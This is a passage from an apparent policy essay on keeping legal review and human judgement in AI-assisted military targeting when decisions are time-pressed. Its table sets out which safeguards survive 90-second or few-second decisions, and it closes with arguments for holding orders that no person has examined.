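This argument rests partly on confusing the number of strikes with the time available for each. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and an hour of legal review for each would take about 43 lawyers working eight-hour shifts. An army may not want to pay for that many lawyers, but that is a staffing decision, not a limit on how fast people think. In The Cove's case, intelligence staff had watched the target's routine for 16 hours before the 90 seconds began, and a lawyer could have read much of the file in that time.

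Software could also free time for review. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon claim that, in an exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about a target's civilian surroundings by 97%. Nobody has independently verified the claim. If it were true, commanders could spend the time saved on checking or on more strikes.

Some decisions must be made in seconds, such as whether a ship's crew should fire at an approaching aircraft. The table gives a rough judgment of how much of each measure would remain in such cases.

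| Measure | With 90 seconds | With a few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Officer judges first | A spoken answer and one reason | Unlikely to work |
| Software reports only concerns | One line on what it could not read | A warning signal at most |
| Written reasons | A voice recording | Only afterwards |
| Planted orders and practice failures | Done beforehand | Done beforehand, though habit may take over |
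| Accountability for accuracy | Useful if the officer can still look at something | Belongs mainly with whoever set the time limit |
| Human lawyer | A few questions | Only in advance |
| Rule on silence | Applies to precautions that were feasible | Covers very little the officer could do |
| Option generator | Two simple choices, including not attacking | Unlikely to work |
| Advance directive | Works for foreseen cases | Works for foreseen cases |

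The measures that survive best are those people carry out before the decision. This favours training, advance directives and careful design, but an officer with only a few seconds to decide is mostly applying judgments made earlier. If nobody foresaw a school beside the target when making those judgments, the legality check may be the only remaining safeguard that could catch the problem.

The law judges haste by its circumstances. Sari and Evans expect more certainty from a headquarters attacking planned targets at a time of its choosing than from a patrol returning fire in an ambush. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that creates time pressure by choosing a faster method cannot use that pressure to excuse the precautions it missed. The counterargument that a fast enemy leaves no choice is persuasive for a ship under missile attack, but much less so when the target is a warehouse that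 could be attacked an hour later.

French and Lindsay also doubt that the faster side always gains. They note that critics of the military theory behind that belief think it fits air combat better than fighting in cities, where a bad decision made quickly can be worse than a late one. Headquarters could therefore, by default, hold any order that no person has had time to examine, whether or not the software flagged it, unless someone's life depends on an immediate strike.
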